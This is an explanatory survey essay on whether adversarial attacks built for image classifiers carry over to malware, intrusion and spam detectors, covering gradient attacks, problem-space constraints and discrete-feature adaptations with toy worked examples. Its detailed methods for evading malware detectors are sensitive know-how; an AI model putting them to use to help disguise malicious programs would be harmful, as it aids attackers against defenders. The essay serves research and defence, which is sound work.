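# Whether adversarial attacks developed on images carry over to information security

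## Adversarial examples and what makes security data different

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the picture correctly gives it a wrong label, often with high confidence. Interest rose sharply after 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition, fail in this way. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) counted more than 150 papers from the previous two years.

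Antivirus products classify programs as malicious or benign, and intrusion detectors and mail filters do the same for network traffic and messages. In an evasion attack, someone alters a malicious input so that an already trained detector classifies it as benign. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, consider such attacks more relevant to security than to images, since malware authors want to get past detectors, while few people have a motive to make a cat look like a dog. Yet most published attacks, even those at security conferences, concern images. One reason they give is that attacks on security data are harder to carry out. An image is still an image after any pixel changes colour, whereas a program may crash if a few arbitrary bytes are changed.

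### The attack on an image

An image classifier receives an image as a list $x$ of pixel brightness values. The image has a correct label $y$, and the model has trained parameters $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. In most image classifiers, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and large when it is close to zero.

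Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation computes this gradient, just as it computes the gradients used in training.

The attacker also needs a limit, since with unlimited changes a picture of a cat can simply become a picture of a dog. The perturbation budget is the most change that an attack may make. Image researchers usually set it as a number $\varepsilon$ and let no pixel move by more than that. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an attack that spends the whole budget in one step, the fast gradient sign method:

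$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so each pixel gets brighter or darker by $\varepsilon$, whichever would raise the loss.

A model that classifies two-pixel pictures shows how this works. It computes the score $z = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$ and outputs "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The picture shows a cat, and its pixels are $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.4$ on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so $z = 0.2$. Logistic regression, a simple model that converts such a score into a probability, gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, which means a loss of 0.60. The gradient of the loss is $(-1.35,\ 0.90)$ and its sign is $(-1, +1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack darkens the first pixel to 0.4 and brightens the second to 0.5. The new score is $1.2 - 1.0 - 0.5 = -0.3$, the loss rises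 to 0.85, and the output is "dog". The direction of the change matters, because brightening both pixels by the same 0.1 would have raised the score to 0.3 and left the label correct.

The step moved the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, $0.1 \times (3 + 2) = 0.5$. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this shift grows with the number of pixels, even if the change to each pixel stays the same. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the shift is $\varepsilon m n$. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If the average size of the weights stayed at 2.5, changing each pixel by 0.001 would move the score by almost 2.

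With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues drove the error rate on handwritten digits to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network, which gave its wrong labels an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read such digits easily. The researchers concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. That explanation failed a direct test reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), although the test did not challenge the error rates. An image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, and the network bends more along the attack's direction than along a random one.

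Since the gradient of a deep network changes from place to place, one long step can go astray. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many short steps instead, and after each one clipped any pixel that had strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a case of projected gradient descent:

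$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the length of a step, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. In the two-pixel example with $\alpha = 0.06$, the first step leads to $(0.44,\ 0.46)$ and the second to $(0.38,\ 0.52)$. Both pixels have now moved by 0.12, over the budget, so the projection returns them to $(0.4,\ 0.5)$. On a linear model, this is the same point the single step reached, but on deep networks the repeated version is the stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

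Attackers do not always control the exact pixels that an image classifier receives. Kurakin and colleagues printed their altered pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to the classifier, which still mislabelled a large fraction of them, even though the lighting, the angle and the printer had changed the pixels unpredictably. An attack on images can therefore work despite some loss of control over the input. This is harder with security data, because small unplanned changes are more likely to make the data invalid, whereas a slightly blurred picture is still a picture.

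### What the attacker knows

Computing $\nabla_x L$ requires access to the model. An attack with full knowledge of the model is a white-box attack. Biggio and Roli treat this as the worst case, which is useful to a designer because it gives an upper bound on the damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's outputs. If these include a confidence score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of neighbouring inputs. If the model returns only a verdict, the attacker has less information. Biggio and Roli also describe an intermediate "gray-box" attacker, who knows, for instance, the features and the type of model but not the trained parameters.

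An attacker without access to the target's gradient can use the gradient of a substitute model to prepare adversarial examples, then use them on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works to the extent that different models misclassify the same altered inputs, which they often do. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with two networks that classify handwritten digits, one trained normally and one hardened against attack. Examples prepared on the hardened network fooled the normal one 40.9% of the time, about half the 89.4% rate for a direct attack on a normal network of the same kind.

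Black-box attackers usually know something about the system they are attacking, despite the name. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that runs programs and watches their behaviour. Inserting code that never executes will have no effect on such a detector, however many times the attacker tries. To evade it, the attacker has to know roughly what kinds of features it uses. With images, everyone already knows that the features are pixels.

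### Programs, packets and messages

A malware detector usually works on a summary of a program, such as which system functions it calls or how often certain keywords occur. The feature mapping is the function that converts a real object in the problem space, such as a program, into a vector of numbers in the feature space. For images, the two spaces are nearly the same, so an attacker who computes new pixel values has the new image. A gradient step against a malware detector yields only a vector, and there may be no program with that vector. A realisable attack produces a real, working object, so it must satisfy domain constraints, the rules an altered object must obey to remain valid and keep its function.

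Malware detection illustrates these constraints clearly. An attacker can append text to the end of a Windows program without changing what the program does, but overwriting an arbitrary byte in the middle of an instruction can make the instruction invalid and crash the program. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that if an attacker replaces the call that writes a file with the call that reads one, the program may still run but no longer do what its author intended. Ransomware, for example, makes no money if it reads files without overwriting them.

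In network intrusion detection, the objects are packets or flows, which are sequences of packets. A sender can pause longer between packets, which changes the timing features but leaves the content intact. But if the sender changes the length stated in a packet's header so that it no longer matches the content, the receiving machine is likely to discard the packet and the attack it carries.

Phishing and spam detectors classify web pages and messages that must work on a human reader. Adding a paragraph of ordinary words to a spam message changes its word counts and takes the spammer little effort. Removing the link, or the form where the victim types a password, would make the message look far more innocent but also useless to the spammer.

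These objects also differ from images in what counts as a "small" change. In image research, $\varepsilon$ stands for what a person would fail to notice. Nobody inspects a program byte by byte before running it, so in malware research $\varepsilon$ has to stand for something else, such as the attacker's effort or the risk of breaking the file. Often there is no natural scale. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether replacing a call that writes a file with one that reads a file is a smaller change than replacing it with one that writes to the system registry. Program features also differ in how hard they are to change. Appending text to a program is easy and adding system calls is laborious, whereas all pixels are equally easy to change.

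Gradient attacks nonetheless reached security data early. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent with a projection step against detectors of malicious PDF documents. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, credits this work as the first to show that learning algorithms are vulnerable to evasion by optimisation, before the discovery in deep networks. The detectors counted occurrences of about 100 keywords that mark the embedded objects in a file. Removing an object tends to corrupt a PDF, while adding one is easy, so the researchers required $x^0 \leq x$, meaning that no keyword count could fall below its original value. They measured the attack budget as the number of added keywords.

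In an experiment with 500 malicious and 500 benign files, detectors were set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of benign files. Adding 5 to 10 keywords got nearly every malicious file past a linear detector. A transfer attack did only slightly worse, although its substitute model was trained on just 100 files. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of features favoured the attack. Keyword counts are easy to invert, because anyone can add objects to a file to match the desired counts. Other features, such as counts of short overlapping byte sequences, provide no such way to turn a desired vector back into a file.

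### Spam filters in 2004

The study of evasion is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli call 2014 the wrong start date for the field and put its origin in 2004, with work on spam. Spammers were by then misspelling the words that filters looked for and padding their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this into a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence that each word gives for or against spam. Every change to a message has a cost for the spammer, and getting a message through has a value. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that carries the message over the filter's threshold, and makes them only if

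$$W(x, x') < \Delta U_A$$

where $W$ is the total cost of turning message $x$ into $x'$ and $\Delta U_A$ is what the spammer gains when the filter passes the message instead of catching it. If the cheapest disguise costs more than that, the spammer sends the message unaltered. The costs have a practical meaning, since a spammer will not edit a message to the point where it no longer sells the product.

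Dalvi and colleagues also distinguished this problem from concept drift, in which a detector becomes less accurate because its input data change over time. Methods for adjusting to drift are designed for changes that don't depend on the detector, but here the data change because of the filter, and a new filter causes further changes.

In the model, each side knows everything relevant about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied attackers who have to reverse-engineer the classifier, an early form of the black-box setting. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. When defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, the spammers added random noise to the images. They were altering pixels to defeat automated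 readers years before the work on deep networks, and they did it without gradients.

### Deep learning in security by 2018

In *Deep Learning in Information Security*, Thaler, Menkovski and Petkovic (2018) surveyed the field when deep learning was new to it. They searched leading security and machine-learning venues for work published between January 2007 and May 2018 and kept 77 of 177 candidate papers. Of these, 66 applied deep learning to a security task and 11 examined the security of deep learning itself.

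Most of the tasks in the survey involved images or audio. More than a third of the papers dealt with biometrics, such as recognising a face, an iris or a voice, and another prominent group broke CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text and picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Far fewer papers covered malware analysis and intrusion detection. One of the malware papers converted programs into pictures, with registers, flags and memory as red, green and blue, so that an image network could classify them. The adversarial work was also mainly about images. It included ways to craft altered pictures with and without access to the model, and defences that try to filter out such pictures or reduce their effect. One research team used adversarial images defensively, in a CAPTCHA that people could solve and networks could not.

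Thaler and colleagues explain this pattern by domain independence, their term for the idea that a deep-learning method that succeeds on one type of data will probably succeed on similar data in another field. If so, adversarial examples carry over to face recognition almost automatically, because a face scan is an image. We can't assume the same for programs and packets. Thaler and colleagues themselves stress that these data are very different, because they are highly structured, have fields with fixed meanings, and come from opponents who keep changing their methods. The survey covered only deep learning and left out workshop papers, so it doesn't include all evasion research, but it does show that in 2018 a claim of wide applicability in security was based largely on work with images.

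### Four separate questions

"Wide applicability" bundles together several claims, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

1. Do adversarial examples exist once the altered object must remain valid and keep its function? The PDF experiment answers yes for one file format and for detectors with about 100 features, nearly all of which an attacker could increase. A detector whose features leave the attacker little freedom might come out differently.

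2. Do the gradient methods developed on images find such examples better than simpler search does? The PDF experiment gives some reason for doubt. The gradient of a linear detector is the same everywhere, so the attack amounted to raising the most heavily weighted keyword count to its cap and then moving on to the next. A sorted list of weights would have served as well. On small neural networks the plain gradient attack often stalled, because the detector's output was almost flat around the malicious files, and it took an added term, which pulled each file towards known benign ones, to get it moving.

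3. Do attackers have reason to use them? The inequality of Dalvi and colleagues applies to the attacker's tools as much as to the message. A spammer who gets through with misspelled words gains nothing from training a substitute model, and a high success rate in a laboratory does not change that.

4. Do defenders gain from the generated samples? Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them, is the main way to use them. Mądry and colleagues express it as choosing $\theta$ to minimise the average of $\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$, the loss under the worst allowed change. Their best model for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tried, and their model for small colour photographs kept 46%. Any protection of this kind covers only the changes in $S$. If $S$ consists of vectors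 that no working program can have, the training may harden a detector against attacks that nobody can carry out, and Biggio and colleagues expected that greater security would probably cost more false alarms.

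## What theory says about attacks under constraints

A gradient attack on a malware detector produces a vector of numbers, but the attacker needs a program. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) give a general account of how the two relate in the extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, a paper first published in 2020 with Fabio Pierazzi as lead author. They define what counts as a real attack in any domain, then prove that one condition is necessary for such an attack and another is sufficient.

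### From objects to vectors and back

Let $z$ be a real object, such as an Android app, and let $\varphi$ be the feature mapping, so that the detector's model receives only the vector $x = \varphi(z)$. The model computes a score $h(x)$ and reports malware if the score is positive. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that satisfies a set of constraints $\Omega$ and makes $h(x+\delta)$ negative. To use the result, the attacker must then find a real object $z'$ with $\varphi(z') = x + \delta$.

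Usually there is no way to do this. *REPLICANT* (2026), which deals with evading malware detectors, attributes the difficulty to the information lost in feature extraction. If a detector records only which permissions an app requests and which system functions its code mentions, many different apps share one vector. The attacker can use any of those apps, but some vectors belong to no working app, such as one that shows a call to a function but none of the components the call depends on. Even where a suitable app exists, the vector doesn't show how to build it.

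The mapping to feature vectors has no gradient either. An image network also turns its input into internal features that nobody can convert back into a unique picture, but every step is differentiable, so the chain rule carries the gradient back to the pixels and the attacker never needs the inverse. Cortellazzi and colleagues put images, audio and text in this group, and class the mappings for programs and PDF files as neither invertible nor differentiable. For example, a parser that checks whether an app calls a certain function outputs only yes or no, and no small edit to the code can change that output gradually. The gradient therefore reaches the feature vector but not the code.

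### Four constraints on a real attack

In the problem space, the attacker applies a sequence of transformations $T$ to the object itself. Cortellazzi and colleagues place four constraints on the sequence.

The available transformations, $\mathcal{T}$, are the changes the attacker can make. On an image, the attacker can set any pixel to any whole number from 0 to 255. The attacker can change a finished program in far fewer ways, perhaps only by appending bytes or inserting code from other programs.

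Preserved semantics means that the altered object still performs its function. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so the definition relies on a suite of tests, $\Upsilon$, whose results must be the same before and after the change. These tests can take a lot of work. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) points out that people can check some kinds of altered input themselves, but someone has to run a program or replay a network flow to confirm that it is still malicious.

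Plausibility means that the object looks real to a person who inspects it. For instance, altered source code should look as if a programmer wrote it. Cortellazzi and colleagues check this with a set of manual tests, $\Pi$. The requirement restricts the attacker less when nobody inspects the object.

Robustness to preprocessing requires the altered object to pass unchanged through every step in $\Lambda$, the set of cleaning steps a defender may apply before the model sees the object. For example, a defender may compress an image, which removes faint pixel patterns, or strip a program of code that can never run. This requirement can conflict with preserved semantics. Code that never runs is the safest thing to add to a program because it cannot change the program's behaviour, but a dead-code remover deletes it.

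The attack is then a constrained minimisation:

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; h(\varphi(T(z))) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau(T(z)) = \tau(z), \quad \pi(T(z)) = 1, \quad A(T(z)) = T(z)$$

for every test $\tau$ in $\Upsilon$, every test $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every cleaning step $A$ in $\Lambda$. The attack succeeds if the score it reaches is below zero. The symbol $\Gamma$ stands for all four constraints together.

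Image attacks fit the same scheme, but a single number, the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, stands in for both preserved semantics and plausibility. A computer can instantly check whether a change stays within this budget, while no comparable check exists for programs. The speed of the check matters because a search may have to try thousands of candidates.

### Side-effect features

Suppose an attacker wants to add one feature to a malicious app, a call to some harmless system function. The call needs valid parameters, and the app must import whatever the function depends on. Each of these additions can switch on further features that the attacker never wanted. Cortellazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and collect them in a vector $\eta$, so that the real object ends up at

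$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

The gradient does not determine $\eta$, so $\eta$ can raise or lower the score. It also varies between programs, because importing a library adds nothing new to a program that already imports it. The attacker therefore cannot compute $\eta$ once and reuse it for every program.

Similarly, padding network packets to raise their average length also raises the total number of bytes and the bytes per second, and a detector may use all three. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the best real traffic an attacker can produce is not guaranteed to resemble the feature vector the attacker was aiming for.

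Cortellazzi and colleagues compare this to the projection step in gradient attacks on images. For pixels, projection only requires clipping each value to its allowed range. But the set of vectors that belong to working programs may consist of disconnected regions, and no formula describes its boundary. The attacker therefore can't calculate the nearest valid point and has to search for one by altering real programs.

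When an attacker converts the lowest-scoring vector that $\Omega$ permits into a real object, the score can only rise or stay the same, because real objects are a subset of what $\Omega$ permits. A vector that scores just below the detector's threshold may end up on either side of it after conversion. An attacker who works from vectors therefore has reason to aim well below the threshold, even though an object just below it would evade detection.

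### When an attack must exist

The necessary condition is that the attack works in feature space. With $\models$ for "obeys", it reads

$$\exists\, \delta \models \Omega : \; h(x+\delta) < 0$$

To prove this, suppose some valid sequence of transformations evades the detector. Each step shifts the feature vector, and the shifts add up to a total change $\delta^\dagger$. The rules $\Omega$ are never stricter than the real constraints $\Gamma$, so $\delta^\dagger$ also satisfies $\Omega$ and is the feature-space attack that the condition requires. Therefore, if no feature-space attack satisfies $\Omega$, no valid sequence of transformations can evade the detector.

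This makes feature-space experiments useful as a first test. They take little work, and a proof that no vector evades the detector would spare researchers from having to alter programs. But the rules in $\Omega$ must allow everything that a real attacker can do. If a researcher lets the attack change at most 20 features, but a real attacker could change 50 and keep the program working, a failed attack rules out very little. A failed attack also doesn't prove that no evading vector exists. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the worst case within a perturbation budget is usually intractable to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it with the best attack they have.

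The sufficient condition adds a second requirement, that the attacker can reach every permitted vector with a valid transformation:

$$\forall\, \delta \models \Omega \;\; \exists\, T : \; T(z) \models \Gamma \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta$$

If both statements hold, the attacker finds a vector that evades the detector and then builds an object with that vector. Cortellazzi and colleagues prove this by changing one feature at a time. An attacker who can change any single feature by any amount, without changing the others, can apply $\delta$ one entry at a time.

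Images meet this requirement because setting one pixel to 200 forces no change in any other, so $\eta = 0$. Programs usually don't, because adding one feature adds others, and removing some features also removes the malicious behaviour. Bytes appended to the end of a Windows program are much like pixels, though, since the attacker can give each one any value. For such cases, Cortellazzi and colleagues state a corollary that an attacker who can freely control only some of the features may restrict the search to those. The PDF keyword counts in the experiment by Biggio and colleagues were close to freely controllable, as long as the attacker only increased them.

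Failing the sufficient condition doesn't make a detector safe. The condition requires every permitted vector to be reachable, but an attacker needs only one reachable vector with a negative score. The researchers' own attack on an Android detector succeeded with every app their tool could alter, even with side-effect features included. But such a vector may not exist for a given program and detector, and even if it does, no fixed search budget guarantees finding it, as Rullo (2026) argues in *Phantomware*.

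Because pixels can be changed independently, any vector of pixel values that fools an image classifier is also a valid image, but this does not guarantee that the classifier is vulnerable. Some theorems show that adversarial examples must exist under certain assumptions about the data, but *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a result showing that they are not inevitable if the data of each class are concentrated in a small enough region. Researchers are still studying whether photographs satisfy either set of assumptions.

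### A detector with five features

A small example shows how the constraints decide the outcome. The detector checks whether an app has each of five features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and computes

$$h(x) = 2.0x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 1.0x_3 - 1.8x_4 - 1.2x_5 - 0.5$$

Features 1 and 2 are typical of malware, and the other three are typical of benign apps. A malicious app with only features 1 and 2 scores $2.0 + 1.5 - 0.5 = 3.0$. To evade the detector, the attacker has to bring the score below zero.

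An attacker who can change any feature freely, as with pixels, needs two changes. The largest drop from a single change is 2.0, from removing feature 1, which is not enough. Removing feature 1 and adding feature 4 gives $3.0 - 2.0 - 1.8 = -0.8$.

But feature 1 may be a trace of the code that steals the victim's data, in which case the attacker can't remove it. If the attacker can only add features, there are three to choose from and eight possible combinations, whose scores are in the middle column of the table. Adding features 4 and 5 brings the score exactly to the threshold. Adding all three takes it to $-1.0$, and the app passes as benign.

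| Features added | Score if each feature comes alone | Score if feature 4 brings in feature 6 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | −1.0 | 0.3 |

Now suppose that the code for feature 4 works only with a certain component, and that the detector has a sixth feature for this component, with a weight of 1.3. An attacker who adds feature 4 must also add the component, so the score falls by 0.5 instead of 1.8. The lowest score the attacker can reach is 0.3, which the detector still classifies as malware. No attack exists, although the detector and the app are otherwise the same as before.

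If a researcher left the component out of $\Omega$, the feature-space attack would appear to succeed at $-1.0$, but no working app would have that vector. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) writes rules on features as inequalities of the form $g(x) \le b$, which can express both limits on single features and dependencies between them. The missing rule here is $x_4 - x_6 \le 0$, meaning that feature 4 can't be present without feature 6. Once $\Omega$ includes this rule, the feature-space search finds nothing, and the necessary condition then rules out a real attack too. For a detector with thousands of features, though, nobody can write down all such rules in advance. The alternative is to start from real pieces of code and record which features each one adds, so that the attacker considers only changes that real code can produce. *REPLICANT* describes this as the most established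 approach for Android malware.

The result also depends on which transformations are available to the attacker. If another piece of code supplied feature 4 and brought in a feature of weight 0.6 instead, the total would be $-0.4$ and the attack would work again. A finding that no attack exists therefore applies only to the given transformations.

### Attackers who need not hide their changes

The constraints discussed so far all make the attacker's task harder than it is with images, but another difference makes it easier. An image attack must keep its changes small, whereas a malware author can change a program by any amount, as long as it still runs and does its damage.

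In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues questioned the rules followed by well over fifty papers on defences, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past an automated copyright check, but the viewers want the stream and will accept a cropped picture. In the literature's favourite example, an attacker puts subtle marks on a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars, but knocking the sign over is easier and works on every model.

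Gilmer and colleagues call spam and malware payload-constrained attacks, meaning that the attacker may submit anything that delivers the advertisement or runs the malicious code. The attacker need not start from an existing input. Spammers who put their text into pictures composed the pictures from scratch to get past the filter, so there was no original from which to measure a distance. Gilmer and colleagues also find it implausible that a malware author would take a random malicious file and change only a few of the features the defender uses. Some viruses already encrypt their payload and vary the code that decrypts it, so their copies bear little resemblance to one another.

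Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues. They ignored the limit on the size of changes and altered the background of each picture while leaving the digit plainly legible, which reduced accuracy to zero. An even simpler attack drew a random line across the image, without any knowledge of the model, and typically needed about six tries to cause an error. Handwritten digits are a toy problem, but the experiment shows that resistance to small changes need not extend to large ones that leave the content intact.

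In the five-feature example, no attack existed for someone who could only add to the finished app file. But the app's author, who has the source code, might find another way to steal the data that doesn't trigger feature 1. That would lower the score to 1.0, and adding feature 5 would then lower it to $-0.2$.

Security constraints allow a different set of attacks than image constraints do, not just a smaller one. Most vectors within a small distance of a malicious program don't correspond to any working program, so an attacker can't use them. But the attacker can use the many working programs that lie far outside that distance. A test that measures robustness within a small distance can therefore count attacks that nobody could carry out and miss some that are feasible.

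Carlini and colleagues agree that keeping changes small may not matter for malware, where an attack only has to preserve the malicious behaviour and evade the detector. They still defend tests with a fixed budget, arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. This argument holds for images, where a realistic attacker can nearly always make the small changes as well, but not for programs. The five-feature detector, for example, fails against two free changes but withstands every valid addition once feature 6 is taken into account.

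Gilmer and colleagues recommend treating any defence that raises the ordinary error rate as a loss of security. An attacker can submit unaltered samples until one gets through, and a model that makes more mistakes lets more of them pass. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a separate passage, arguing that the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. Which view is right for malware probably depends on the attacker. A criminal group that produces thousands of variants a day benefits from every percentage point of missed samples, whereas a group with one carefully built tool needs an evasion that works for that tool.

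### Measuring effort without distance

If distance is a poor measure of what an attacker can do, researchers need another one. With yes-or-no features, the obvious choice is to count how many change, and both Carlini and colleagues and *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* lean towards it. The latter argues that which features an attacker can change matters more than how far. But counts can mislead too, because a single piece of inserted code may switch on dozens of features. Cortellazzi and colleagues warn that a detector can look robust because evading it takes many feature changes, even when the edits to the program are no harder to make.

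For network traffic, *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) proposes sorting features by whether the sender can change them directly, can influence them only indirectly, or cannot affect them. Earlier work had established that allowing unrestricted changes to feature vectors overstates the practical risk, but had not specified which features belong in each group.

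*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) limits the attacker by the financial cost of changing an input instead of by the distance between the original and the altered input. In fraud detection, an attacker may have a fixed budget and may gain far more from one successful attempt than from another, so the model needs protection against the evasions that would be profitable. The same reasoning underlies the inequality of Dalvi and colleagues, in which a spammer disguises a message only if the disguise costs less than it earns. A detector that an attacker can always evade may therefore still be useful, because evading it may cost more than it earns. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about malware classifiers that rely on features that are expensive to alter.

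None of this shows how often attacks exist. Whether one exists depends on the sample, even for a single detector. A second malicious app that has only feature 2 scores 1.0 on the five-feature model, and adding feature 5 lowers its score to $-0.2$. This app can evade the detector by additions alone, without feature 4 and the unwanted feature that comes with it, but the first app can't. To estimate the proportion for a real detector, researchers have to alter many real samples and count the ones that both evade it and still work. The result is a lower limit, because a better search might find attacks that theirs missed. They also have to report the samples that their tools broke or could not process, since leaving those out inflates the success rate.

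Theory also leaves out how much effort and risk an attack involves. The equations are the same whether an evasion takes two minutes of computing or a month of a skilled programmer's time. An attacker also has to consider that each query to the detector may alert the defender, and that the altered program must be tested to confirm it still works. Attackers will weigh all this against the effort of encrypting the payload or writing a new program.

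## How image attacks are adapted to discrete data

A gradient describes how very small changes to an input affect a model's output. An attacker can raise a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.51 and still have an image, but a yes-or-no feature, such as whether an app requests a permission, can only be 0 or 1. The smallest possible change is a jump from 0 to 1, and the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to the effect of that jump.

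Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95, but the output barely changed when the second input was near 0. If an attacker can only set the inputs to 0 or 1 and starts at (1, 0), the derivative there is close to zero, even though changing the second input to 1 changes the answer from 0 to 1.

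The 256 possible values of a byte are labels, so 65 need not be more like 66 than like 200. Networks that read raw bytes therefore begin with an embedding table, which assigns each byte value a row of numbers learned in training. An attacker can compute a gradient for the row but not for the byte itself, and a small step away from the row usually ends at a point that matches no byte's row.

### Rounding a continuous solution

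The simplest adaptation is to run an ordinary gradient attack, letting yes-or-no features take values such as 0.3 or 0.7, and then round the results. Deterministic rounding turns every value above a threshold, typically 0.5, into 1 and the rest into 0. Randomised rounding turns 0.7 into 1 with a probability of 70%. For bytes, the equivalent of rounding is to choose the byte whose embedding is nearest to the point the attack reached.

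Rounding can undo the attack. Suppose a malicious app scores 2.0, a score below zero means "benign", and the attacker can add any of ten features, each of which lowers the score by 0.5. An attack that minimises the sum of squared changes sets all ten features to 0.41, which lowers the score to −0.05. Deterministic rounding then returns every feature to 0 and the score to 2.0. Randomised rounding succeeds only if it sets at least five features to 1, which happens in about 39% of attempts.

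Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, proposed rounding the features in order of how far the attack had moved them, and querying the detector after each one. In the example, this stops after five features with a score of −0.5. They compared the three ways of rounding on vectors of 10,000 yes-or-no features from Android apps. With an image attack that minimises squared changes, their method evaded an undefended network every time, while the better of the two older methods evaded it 49.45% of the time. With an attack designed to change few features, the older methods weakened the attack much less, and the better one reached 94.88%. How much rounding weakens an attack therefore depends largely on whether the continuous attack made a few large changes or many small ones.

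### Choosing features one at a time

Papernot and colleagues avoided small changes altogether, although they were working with images. Their attack computes how each input feature affects each output of the network, picks the most useful feature, changes it by a fixed amount and repeats. To make the network choose a target class $t$, it ranks the features with an adversarial saliency map:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \, \left| \sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

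Here $F_j$ is the output for class $j$. A feature gets a high value if increasing it raises the target's output and lowers the others.

On images of handwritten digits, very few single pixels had both a positive derivative for the target class and a negative total derivative for the other classes, so the researchers chose pixels in pairs. For example, one pixel may have a derivative of 5 for the target and a total of 0.1 for the other classes, while another may have −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but the pair does, because its derivatives add up to 4.5 and −5.9. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of cases and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784.

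The version that brightened pixels raised each chosen pixel by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, taking it to its maximum. Switching a feature from 0 to 1 is the same change, so the method needs little adaptation for yes-or-no features. A malware detector has two classes whose probabilities sum to one, so any change that raises the probability of "benign" lowers that of "malicious" by the same amount, and the map reduces to ranking the features by a single derivative. The ranking still uses the slope at the starting point to predict the effect of a full jump, so the weakness in the AND example remains.

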